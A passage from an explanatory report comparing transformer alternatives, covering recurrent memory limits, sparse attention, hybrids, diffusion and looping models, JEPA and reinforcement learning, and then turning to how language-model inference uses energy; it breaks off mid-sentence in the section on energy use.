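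The results also bear on Byrnes's example of a program that learns Breakout. A frozen transformer could in principle carry out that learning by writing down every change to the program's weights, but the computation required supports Byrnes's view that such imitation is hopeless in practice. If a small learner has a million weights and updates them all a million times, the transformer would have to write at least 10¹² numbers. With 37 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V3, that would take about 7×10²² FLOP, roughly ten billion times the 6×10¹² FLOP needed to run the learner directly.

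### A memory of fixed size

Recurrent models carry a memory of fixed size from token to token, so the millionth token takes no more computation or storage than the first. A transformer has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its storage grows with the length of the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the storage for one layer at a context of about 32,000 tokens as 512 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes) with ordinary attention, 128 MiB with a common memory-saving variant, and 1.05 MiB with a modern recurrent layer.

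The drawback is that the recurrent model forgets. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Repeat After Me* for the task of repeating a random string. A string of *L* tokens from an alphabet of *D* symbols can take *D*^*L* forms. A memory with *M* possible states can produce at most *M* different outputs, so the model can correctly repeat at most a fraction *M*/*D*^*L* of the strings. To be right even half the time, it needs nearly *L* × log₂ *D* bits of memory.

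A transformer with two layers can do the same task by taking the last few symbols it has written, finding them in the original and writing the symbol that follows them there. This method can fail only if the same run of symbols occurs twice. In a random string of *L* symbols, drawn from *D* possible symbols, the probability that a run of *n* symbols repeats is below *L*²/*D*^*n*. For a string of 1,000 letters, a 26-letter alphabet and runs of eight, this is less than one in 200,000.

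Suppose, for example, that a recurrent model reads a list of 1,000 names with random ten-digit phone numbers and only then learns whose number to give. Each number contains log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33.2 bits, so the model needs at least 33,200 bits of memory to be able to give any number on the list, not counting the names. A memory of 1,000 32-bit values holds 32,000 bits, which is enough for about 960 entries. A larger memory raises this limit but doesn't remove it, because the number of bits needed grows in proportion to the length of the list.

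The transformer keeps the whole list in memory. At 20 tokens per entry, the list is 20,000 tokens long and takes up about 78 MiB per layer with the memory-saving kind of attention. When the question ends with "John Powell", the query matches the place after that name in the list, and attention copies the first digits. The next query matches the place after those digits, and so on. For each token of the answer, the transformer must compare a query with all 20,000 stored keys, so recall requires arithmetic as well as storage.

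If the name comes before the list, the task is easy for both designs, because the recurrent model can ignore every other entry. In a similar test by Jelassi and colleagues, with the item to look up given first, recurrent models trained on short lists worked perfectly on longer ones and beat some of the transformers. A fixed memory is therefore a handicap mainly when nobody knows in advance which detail will matter, as when an agent reads a large program before looking for a bug.

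The same researchers ran the phone-book test on models already trained on ordinary text: the Pythia transformers and Mamba, a modern kind of recurrent network called a state-space model. When the phone book had about 70 entries or more, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models were generally slightly better than Pythia at predicting text, so comparing average loss would have missed this weakness.

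### Can a recurrent model at least keep track?

Since a recurrent model updates its memory at every token, it looks well suited to following swaps. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, showed that two leading designs, S4 and Mamba, are no better at this in principle than transformers. Both update their memory *h* by the rule

*h*(*i*) = *A*(*i*)·*h*(*i*−1) + *B*(*i*)·*x*(*i*),

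where *x*(*i*) is the current input and *A* and *B* are matrices. Because the rule is linear, a chip can multiply the *A* matrices together in parallel during training, without waiting for each *h*. But S4 uses the same *A* for every token, and Mamba's *A* only multiplies each entry of the memory by a number of its own. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute such simple products, so both models are confined to TC⁰.

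The researchers also trained small models to track permutations of five objects. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. An older kind of recurrent network needed only one layer, but it applies a nonlinear function at each update, which makes it hard to train in parallel. A modified S4, in which each token determines the whole matrix *A*, also needed only one layer. A swap can then become a matrix that exchanges two entries of the memory, and multiplying the matrices in order gives the final arrangement.

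*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) describes a fix that needs less computation, which is to allow negative multipliers. To follow a light switch, a memory of one number can apply *h* → 1 − *h* at each flip, so that it alternates between 1 and 0. This needs a multiplier of −1, but the usual designs allowed only multipliers between 0 and 1. The same change helps DeltaNet, which multiplies its memory by a matrix of the form *I* − *βkkᵀ*, where *k* is a vector of length one computed from the token. If *β* can reach 2, setting *β* = 2 and *k* = (1, −1)/√2 gives a matrix that swaps two entries. Modified models with up to 1.3 billion parameters handled general text about as well as the originals.

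*The Parallelism Tradeoff* suggested that any design as easy to parallelise as the transformer would have similar limits. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that two newer recurrent designs, DeltaNet and the similar RWKV-7, can solve problems believed to lie beyond TC⁰ with only a modest loss of parallelism. They estimate that, for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps becomes about three times as long, compared with 16 to 20 times for nonlinear networks. However, only the nonlinear networks did well in their experiments at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, so some of the tradeoff remains.

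### Putting attention back

Neither these repairs nor writing out steps gives a recurrent model better recall. Once a phone number is gone from its memory, the model can't write it down. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that this limit also blocks tasks that don't look like recall, such as deciding whether a network of links contains a loop or a disconnected part. The paper also proves that a transformer that writes out its steps can imitate a recurrent model that does the same, with only a modest increase in parameters.

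Adding a single transformer layer to the end of a recurrent network is enough to close the gap with transformers. Wen and colleagues proved that such a network, given enough written steps, can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Letting the recurrent network search its own input for a piece of text also closes the gap. In their experiments with very small models, recurrent networks that wrote out their steps did worse as the graph grew from 16 to 64 points, but with search they were almost always right.

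Hybrids, which mix the two kinds of layer, can also do things in one pass that neither kind can do alone. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) gives an example in which a text keeps changing which entry of a list is the current one, and the model must then give that entry's value. The recurrent layers follow the changes, and attention fetches the value. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious why this ability should help on ordinary tests, though their hybrid needed less training data than a similar transformer.

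So the theorems give no reason to think that AGI needs something other than a transformer. They show that designs differ in how much they must store and write to do the same job.

### From possible to affordable

What a design can represent may be a poor guide to what it learns. The larger Mamba models had enough bits of memory to hold some of the texts they failed to copy. The transformers in *The Illusion of State* also needed more and more layers for a puzzle in TC⁰. Either no transformer of fixed depth can solve it, or one can but training did not find the solution.

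The blog post *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* illustrates how a general method can be inefficient with an imaginary industry that sorts lists by insertion, putting each item into its place one at a time. The method works for lists of any length, so sceptics are wrong each time they predict that it will never sort a million items. But it takes about *n*² steps, while better methods take about *n* log *n*. For a million items, that is about 10¹² steps instead of 2×10⁷, or 50,000 times as many. The post suggests that language models may be general and wasteful in the same way, because they store many particular solutions that a better learner would work out when needed.

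Both formulas are known for sorting, but nobody has derived such a formula for language models or for whatever might replace them. The analogy therefore shows that a general method can require too many resources, but not that language models do. A commenter replied that a model can outperform people without using the most efficient method, as long as it does so within an acceptable budget.

### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn by any method?

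*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the far broader claim that, even if human thought is a form of computation, no method can learn it from data in a practical amount of time. Its claimed proof imagines an engineer who can use any learning method and draw examples of what people do in various situations. She has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, whose behavior matches what a person might do clearly more often than chance would.

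The proof links her task to the problem of deciding whether some short program fits a source of data perfectly or no short program does better than chance. An efficient method for the engineer's task would also solve this problem efficiently, because she could run it and check whether the program it found beat chance. The problem was already known to be NP-hard, meaning that an efficient solution would also give efficient solutions to thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

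Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. The proof requires a method that works for any distribution of situations and responses, including ones constructed to hide their pattern, but a learner only has to handle the particular distribution of human behaviour. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also NP-hard, yet software finds the shortest route on real maps with thousands of cities, because the hardness applies to the worst maps.

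Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for each method's built-in preferences for some patterns over others, which determine what it learns easily. His objection defeats the proof, but it does not show that human behaviour is easy to learn. A repaired proof that still covered every method would count against brain-like designs as much as against language models. It also wouldn't provide an energy estimate, because NP-hardness describes how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem, not how much computation a problem the size of human behaviour would need.

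## Which other designs have been built, and what have they shown?

Theorems describe the best weights a network could have, but someone has to train a design to find out how good it is in practice. The fairest test is to train the new design and a transformer on the same data with the same budget. Many developers instead compare their finished system with somebody else's, which may have had different data or more training. Developers have built modified transformers with more than a trillion parameters, but they have tried the designs least like LLMs mainly on puzzles, games and robot arms.

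### Reading only part of the context

Ordinary attention compares each token's query with the key of every earlier token. Sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons. The simplest kind covers only a fixed number of preceding tokens, so it fails when the model needs information from further back.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has built a model in which the network selects which earlier tokens to process. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small additional network, the indexer, that gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. The main attention then processes only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is about one in 60 at a context of 128,000 tokens.

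DeepSeek's test of this design was close to a controlled experiment. The company took an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, and first trained only the indexer, to predict where full attention put its weight. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention, the only change to the architecture, on another 944 billion tokens. The old and new versions did about equally well on standard tests, and users who compared answers on the public site ChatbotArena rated them nearly the same. On an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse version scored four points higher. Ignoring most of the context evidently did not do much harm, though the additional training may have hidden a small loss in performance.

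The indexer still scores every earlier token for each new one, so its work grows with the square of the context length. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the indexer repeats this scoring in every layer, which makes up a significant share of the work of attention at long contexts. DeepSeek's next models reduced this work by merging groups of earlier tokens into single entries before searching them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed, and 10 per cent of the storage for keys and values. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

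The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also shares stored keys and values between layers and keeps them as 4-bit numbers. This main store takes 890 bytes per token, and DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much. For a context of a million tokens, that is 0.9 gigabytes compared with about 390. By DeepSeek's figures, generating a token takes a quarter more arithmetic with a context of a million tokens than with one of 4,000. DeepSeek counts an operation on 4-bit numbers as a quarter of one on 16-bit numbers, so some of the improvement over older models comes from lower precision.

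DeepSeek trained this model with sparse attention from the start, on 45 trillion tokens, so the method is not limited to converting existing models. The company says the model matches the best closed models on the vast majority of benchmarks but trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge. That gap is weak evidence about sparse attention because the models also differ in size.

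Reducing the arithmetic needed for attention saves more overall when the context is longer. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a transformer with vectors of 10,000 numbers does about 8.3 times as much arithmetic to compare tokens as it does for everything else when the context is a million tokens long. At 8,000 tokens, the comparisons add only 7 per cent. Eliminating them would therefore cut the total arithmetic by about 6 per cent at 8,000 tokens and about 89 per cent at a million.

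### Subquadratic's claims

Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, says it has removed the quadratic growth, including from the step that selects which tokens to read. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues claim in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that their attention method needs 64.5 times less arithmetic than full attention at a million tokens. With the vector length assumed above, the arithmetic of the whole model would fall by a factor of about eight, because the feed-forward networks would need as much arithmetic as before.

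At the launch, one of Subquadratic's founders said the company had rebuilt attention from first principles. The company later explained that it had started with an existing open-weight model and replaced its attention. It then trained the model on about a trillion more tokens, according to Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère*. Starting from an existing model undercuts the talk of a wholly new kind of model, but it doesn't discredit the method, since DeepSeek converted its own model in much the same way.

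The data company Appen, which Subquadratic hired, has confirmed some of the numbers. *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) reports that, at a million tokens, the attention code ran 56 times faster than FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for full attention. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) describes a test in which Appen hid one fact in a very long text and asked the model for it, 50 times at each length. The model answered correctly every time at one and two million tokens. At six and 12 million, Appen tested a "nano" variant, which was right 98 per cent of the time, although Subquadratic credits the result at 12 million to SubQ-1.1-Small in its own report.

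Finding one planted sentence is much easier than combining facts from many places. Clubic notes that the auditors also had no access to the weights. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the evidence did not yet justify the claim to have solved quadratic attention, and Verdict describes the linear selection step as unverified. The company has since announced a model with a four-million-token context in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (Subquadratic, 2026), and reports a score of 92.6 per cent at that length on RULER, a set of retrieval tasks. Outsiders with the weights could settle the dispute by measuring how total computation grows with text length and by testing the model on tasks that require combining many distant passages.

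### Recurrent layers with some attention

Hybrids combine recurrent layers, whose memory doesn't grow with the text, with a few attention layers for recall. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe and colleagues, Nvidia, 2024) is one of the best controlled tests of these designs. It compared models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The purely recurrent models matched the transformer on many tasks but, as theory predicts, did worse at copying from the context or learning from examples in it. A hybrid with attention in only four of its 56 layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Nvidia predicted, but did not measure, that the hybrid could generate text up to eight times faster than the transformer.

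Kimi Linear (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a newer recurrent layer that refines DeltaNet. The model has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Three of every four layers are recurrent, and the fourth uses full attention. Moonshot trained this hybrid and a full-attention version with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens, and reported that the hybrid did better on both short and long contexts. The hybrid needs up to 75 per cent less storage for keys and values, because three quarters of its layers keep none. It also generates text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

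Hybrids are already in commercial use. Ramirez and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among recent examples. They compete with these hybrids and argue that the design only delays the problem, because the work in the remaining attention layers still grows with the square of the text's length. A model with attention in a quarter of its layers can cut the number of comparisons by at most a factor of four, however long the text.

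MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built its 456-billion-parameter M1 model as a hybrid but used full attention in every layer of its next model, M2. The MiniMax team explained the decision in a post published by LMSYS (2025). Ramirez and colleagues report that MiniMax's hybrids matched full attention on standard tests but, at larger scale, did clearly worse on questions that require linking several facts. The software for running hybrids was also less mature. Controlled tests at 8 billion parameters might therefore miss a weakness that appears at larger scale. But M1 used an older recurrent layer than Kimi Linear, so Kimi Linear may not have the same weakness.

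### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion language models write by filling in blanks in any order, rather than from left to right. During training, a program picks a fraction *t* at random, hides each token of a text with probability *t*, and has the network predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The penalty is −(1/*t*)·Σ log *p*, summed over the hidden tokens, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. To write a reply, the network starts from a row of blanks, fills them all in, keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, blanks out the rest and repeats the process.

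In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie and colleagues trained such a model, LLaDA, from scratch. It is a transformer that can also use later tokens when processing each token, so it differs from an LLM mainly in its training objective and how it generates text. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1×10²³ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule. The researchers also trained ordinary language models on the same data, and the two kinds performed comparably on six tests, including school mathematics.

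In an earlier study with some of the same researchers, *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024), diffusion models needed about 16 times as much training compute as ordinary ones to reach the same loss. The loss measured for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss, so the real gap may be smaller, but the study gives no reason to expect that training a diffusion model will take less compute.

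Diffusion language models may need less training text than ordinary autoregressive ones. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai and colleagues trained both kinds repeatedly on a limited stock of text. The autoregressive models gained little after about four passes, while the diffusion models kept improving for up to about 100 and ended up performing better. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same text provides new prediction tasks. A developer with little text but spare computing power might therefore choose diffusion.

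Diffusion models are commercially attractive because they are fast. Artificial Analysis measured 1,109 tokens per second for Mercury Coder Mini, a programming model from the company Inception, on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Inception says this is up to ten times faster than ordinary models optimised for speed, at similar quality. Google DeepMind reported 1,479 tokens per second for Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model shown in May 2025. By Google's own figures, Gemini Diffusion scored 89.6 per cent on a test of short programs, close to the 90.2 per cent scored by the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. On graduate-level science questions, it scored only 40.4 per cent, against 56.5 per cent for Flash-Lite. The largest published diffusion model from this period, Ant Group's LLaDA2.0, has 100 billion parameters. Its makers converted it from an ordinary language model.

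A diffusion model can write text faster than an ordinary language model even though it does more arithmetic. An ordinary model with 8 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens in 1,000 passes, using 1.6×10¹³ FLOP. A diffusion model of the same size that refines all 1,000 positions in 100 passes uses 1.6×10¹⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much. It can still finish sooner because the chip fetches the weights from memory only 100 times, and for a single user the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. If the diffusion model instead works through blocks of 32 tokens with eight passes each, it needs 250 passes and only eight times the arithmetic of the ordinary model. A busy server gains less from diffusion because it already spreads each fetch over many users.

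### Small networks that loop

Instead of writing out its steps, a network can run the same layers repeatedly on its own internal numbers before it answers.

The best-known attempt is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the company Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025. It has only 27 million parameters, split between a module that updates quickly and another that updates slowly, an arrangement inspired by the brain. Sapient reported a score of 40.3 per cent on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation measured 32 per cent on unpublished puzzles, which was still remarkable for such a small network.

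The foundation then tested the system's components in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score stayed within about five percentage points, so the brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little to the score. Much of the gain came from an outer loop in which the network receives its previous answer and improves it. When the foundation trained HRM only on the example pairs from the test puzzles, the model still scored 31 per cent on the public set, compared with 41 per cent after the full training, so most of its ability came from training on the puzzles it then had to solve.

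*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that HRM's makers put the solved examples from the test puzzles into the training data in many altered versions, each with its own learned label. The rules allow this, since the examples are part of the question, but the network needs further training before it can attempt a new puzzle. The foundation's cost figure for HRM, $1.48 per puzzle, includes that training.

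Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a scratchpad of numbers. In each round, the network makes seven updates, six to the scratchpad and then one to the answer. It runs three rounds and can repeat all three 16 times, which amounts to 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers in sequence. TRM scored 45 per cent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on those of ARC-AGI-2. On unpublished puzzles, the foundation measured 40 and 6 per cent, at a cost of $1.76 per puzzle for ARC-AGI-1.

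The paper won first place in the paper awards of the 2025 ARC Prize contest. A team called NVARC got the highest score in the contest itself, 24 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each, relying mainly on a small language model fine-tuned on each puzzle. So a language model did better than the looping networks on a tight budget, even on their best-known test.

HRM and TRM use a separately trained network for each kind of task, such as Sudoku, mazes or ARC grids. None of these networks is a general intelligence, and none can read a question or write a program. Their scores show that looping lets a network with few parameters do a lot of reasoning on a narrow problem. They don't show how many parameters a looping network would need to store the same knowledge as an LLM.

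### BDH-CQ

BDH-CQ, a network with 150 million parameters that the company Pathway published in August 2026, removes the retraining. It reads the solved examples one after another and updates a memory, *S*(*t*) = *U*(*S*(*t*−1), *D*(*t*)), where *D*(*t*) is the current example. It then loads the new puzzle into a workspace *H* and improves *H* in a loop, *H*(*r*+1) = *F*(*H*(*r*), *S*), before producing a grid. The weights stay fixed throughout, and Pathway left the test puzzles' examples out of the training data. Pathway has not published the exact formulas for *U* and *F*.

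The system solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, or 29.5 per cent, with two attempts allowed. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 chip, which works out to roughly 600 joules at the chip's rated 700 watts and $0.0007 at a rent of $3 an hour. Engdahl and colleagues compare this with the language model GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2 per cent on its lowest setting at $0.040 per puzzle, 57 times the price. OpenAI's price cut in July lowered the ratio to 11. Elsewhere, the paper gives a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for the same score, which would reduce the two ratios to 15 and 3.

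The comparison is also between the rent for hardware and a retail price. Pathway acknowledges that the rivals' costs may be prices charged for general-purpose models. Those prices have to cover more than the chip, and the customer gets a model that can do much more than solve grid puzzles. Running BDH-CQ more often wouldn't help a customer who wants nearly all the puzzles solved, because repeated requests gave identical answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent, at $0.52 per puzzle.

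The paper describes an "independent" audit that reproduced the score, but the auditors are among its co-authors. Pathway adds that Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, evaluated the results. Neither check used hidden puzzles, and ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from its own hidden test set. This matters because HRM scored eight points lower on hidden puzzles than on public ones.

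The paper's most informative tests use new puzzles that the researchers made after training the system. It learned new colour codes perfectly, getting 96 of 96 grids right, but it failed on two other tasks in ways that a person who understood sorting or swapping would not. In the first, it had to sort bars by height after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was almost perfect with up to five bars, but got 29 of 36 right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding a single example with eight bars raised that last score to 13 of 24. In the second, it could move a small pattern to a marked place every time, but it never managed to move the pattern and swap two of its colours at once.

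Pathway's claims go well beyond these results. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that written chains of reasoning are glued on top of a design poorly suited to learning from experience. In TechRadar's *The post-transformer era has an answer to AI’s energy crisis*, she promised to cut inference costs by a factor of ten or more, but gave no measurement. The company's first paper on the BDH family, from 2025, compared it with GPT-2-style transformers of up to a billion parameters trained on the same data, and found similar performance at equal size. That is a respectable result, but it doesn't show a saving. Engdahl and colleagues write that performance in early experiments with 1 to 600 billion parameters improved with scale much as it does in transformers, but they don't publish the results.

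### Looping inside a language model

Researchers have also built language models that loop, running the same layers more than once per token. Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities (2025), was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens of text and runs its layers up to four times per token. Its developers report that the version with 2.6 billion parameters matches ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Four loops through 2.6 billion weights take about 2.1×10¹⁰ FLOP per token, compared with 2.4×10¹⁰ for one pass through 12 billion, so Ouro needs much less memory than a 12-billion-parameter model but only slightly less arithmetic. Sapient has extended its own design to text with HRM-Text, a one-billion-parameter model that Engdahl and colleagues describe as strong for its size on reading and mathematics.

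### Predicting the gist of a scene

LeCun wants AI to learn how the world works from video, but predicting every pixel wastes computation on details such as the movement of each leaf. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into vectors. A second network predicts the vectors that the encoder would produce for the hidden part, and training reduces the prediction error. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every scene the same vector. To prevent this, V-JEPA, the version for video, computes the hidden part's vectors with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

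Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It plans a movement by predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing the one that brings the scene closest to a picture of the goal. Transformer reports that a robot controlled this way moved objects it had never seen. Meta's researchers found that it took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a model that generates full video. This supports LeCun's point about pixels, though 16 seconds per action is still slow.

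*VL-JEPA* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison with language models. The researchers trained one model to predict the meaning of an image or video's description as a vector, and another, with the same image encoder and data, to write the description token by token. The JEPA version performed better with half as many trainable parameters. It has 1.6 billion parameters in total and was tested on tasks such as classifying and retrieving videos, but not on long reasoning.

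JEPA is mainly a training goal, although the A stands for "architecture". V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer with about a billion parameters, so its arithmetic per token follows the same rule as an LLM's. Any saving has to come from learning more from each example or from not generating pixels and words. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised about a billion dollars in 2026 to develop such models. It hopes they will eventually predict cause and effect outside the physical world too, but the publication Transformer notes that planning by simulation has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks.

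### Learning from experience alone

David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build a system that learns entirely by trial and error. His earlier work provides the best controlled evidence for this approach. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues trained one network to imitate expert players' moves and another of the same design by having it play against itself. The imitator was better at predicting human moves, but within 24 hours the self-taught network was the stronger player.

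Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can simulate the game exactly and play millions of practice games. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, learned a compact model of its surroundings with a recurrent network and practised inside that model. It handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, though it had to learn each one separately. It was also the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

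Learning from experience can be inefficient. Transformer points out that Waymo's driving software has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, and still makes strange mistakes. A system that learns this way would need little text, but it would need a lot of computation for simulation or a lot of time in the real world.

Some former leaders of language model development now think that neither training on text nor learning by trial and error is enough. Jerry Tworek, who worked on large-scale reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, one of the heads of pre-training for Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation to find a new architecture. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarises their reasoning in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Tworek once expected reinforcement learning to bring AGI in 2025.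 Like Sutskever, he now thinks that test scores overstate the models' usefulness. He wants to build the learning procedure into the architecture, so that a model can keep learning after release without forgetting what it already knows. Anil adds that the transformer has too few sequential steps and that writing out tokens is a slow workaround.

They don't insist on abandoning the transformer, and Anil thinks a design that runs badly on available hardware has no practical value. So if they succeed, their design may run on the same chips as today's models. So far the company has announced its aims but no results.

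### How far each design has come

The table gives the largest published scale for each design described here, and the savings as their developers state them.

| Design | Largest scale | Claimed saving | Capability shown | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (DeepSeek) | 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active | At a million tokens, 73% less arithmetic per token and 90% less storage than V3.2 | General language model | Outsiders tested the quality of V3.2; DeepSeek estimated the savings |
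| Sparse attention with linear selection (Subquadratic) | Contexts of 12 million tokens | 64.5 times less attention arithmetic at a million tokens | Retrieval of single facts, programming | Appen, hired by the company |
| Hybrids of attention and recurrence | 456 billion parameters (MiniMax-M1) | Up to six times faster writing at a million tokens (Kimi Linear) | General language model | Mostly the developers; Nvidia ran a controlled test at 8 billion |
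| Diffusion | 100 billion parameters (LLaDA2.0) | Up to ten times faster writing (Mercury) | Conversation, programming | Artificial Analysis measured Mercury's speed |
| HRM and TRM | 27 million and 7 million parameters | Far fewer parameters | ARC grids, Sudoku, mazes | ARC Prize Foundation, on hidden ARC puzzles |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million parameters | 11 to 57 times cheaper than GPT-5.6 Luna | ARC grids | Co-authors and an evaluator named by Pathway, on public puzzles |
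| Looped language models (Ouro) | 2.6 billion parameters | About a quarter of the parameters, with similar arithmetic | Small general language model | The developers |
| JEPA | Between 1 and 2 billion parameters | 16 seconds of planning instead of four minutes; half the trainable parameters | Simple robot movements, video recognition | Meta's researchers |
| Experience alone | One game or task at a time | No need for human examples | Superhuman Go, diamonds in Minecraft | Peer reviewers; in Go, DeepMind's own matches against earlier AlphaGo versions |
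| Core Automation's planned architecture | None published | None measured | None | Nobody |

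## Where does the energy go when a language model is trained and run?

Developers of new designs report savings in arithmetic, storage or speed, none of which converts directly into electricity. A chip draws power both while it calculates and while it waits for data or work. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a chip that draws 700 watts for one second uses 700 joules. One watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules.

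### From operations to joules

A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2×10¹¹ FLOP per token by the 2*N* rule. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose it runs at 10 per cent of peak speed on a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a power draw of 700 watts, roughly an Nvidia H100. Each token then takes two milliseconds and 1.4 joules, and 1,000 tokens take about 0.4 Wh, not counting the rest of the data centre. The energy estimate depends heavily on the assumed 10 per cent, because at full speed the same token would take 0.14 joules.

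Measured energy use is of the same order as the estimates from the method above. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 46 models on Nvidia's H100s and newer B200s. In ordinary conversation, Qwen 3 32B, which uses all its 32 billion parameters for every token, took 0.151 joules per token on a B200. The method gives 0.45 joules, about three times the measured value. For a Qwen model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, the method gives 0.31 joules, while the lowest measured value on difficult science questions was about 0.4. The first estimate is too high and the second too low because the calculation leaves out memory.

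### Fetching the weights

Before a chip can multiply by a weight, it has to fetch the weight from memory. A model that writes one token at a time needs all its active weights again for each token. If each weight takes one byte, 100 billion weights take up 100 gigabytes (GB). An H100 reads at most about 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes 30 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets about 33 tokens per second, at 21 joules each. The arithmetic for a token would take only 0.2 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. (The model wouldn't fit into the 80 GB of one H100, but two chips would read twice as fast and draw twice the power, so the energy per token would be the same.)

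Yang and Armour (2026) measured this case in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, using a server with eight H100s that handled one request at a time. A model with 70 billion parameters, all active and stored in two bytes each, used 33 joules per token, compared with 29 in the calculation above. The match is partly luck, because two differences offset each other. The chips drew 3.2 kilowatts, well below their limit of 5.6, but took about twice as long as the memory's top speed allows.

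Serving users together, which engineers call batching, divides the energy used to fetch the weights among them. Once the weights reach the arithmetic units, the chip can apply them to the next token of many conversations. With *b* users, each token takes 21/*b* joules, until at about 150 users the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching and the energy per token levels off at 0.14 joules. The first example's 10 per cent of peak speed corresponds to about 15 users. Larger batches make each user wait longer, so operators have to limit batch size.

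Real savings from batching are smaller than a factor of 150. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, though they did not start from a single user. Yang and Armour found that single-request runs used 6.6 times as much energy per token on average as a fully loaded server (range 2.9 to 18.5). With single requests, the server's output fell by a factor of 11 but its power fell by a factor of only 1.5, because a chip draws substantial power even when lightly loaded. Someone who runs a model on a private computer loses most of the saving from batching.

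### The memory that users can't share

Batching saves less than the simple calculation predicts partly because users share the weights but not the text. The chip also has to fetch each conversation's own keys and values. While memory rather than arithmetic sets the pace, the H100's energy per token is roughly

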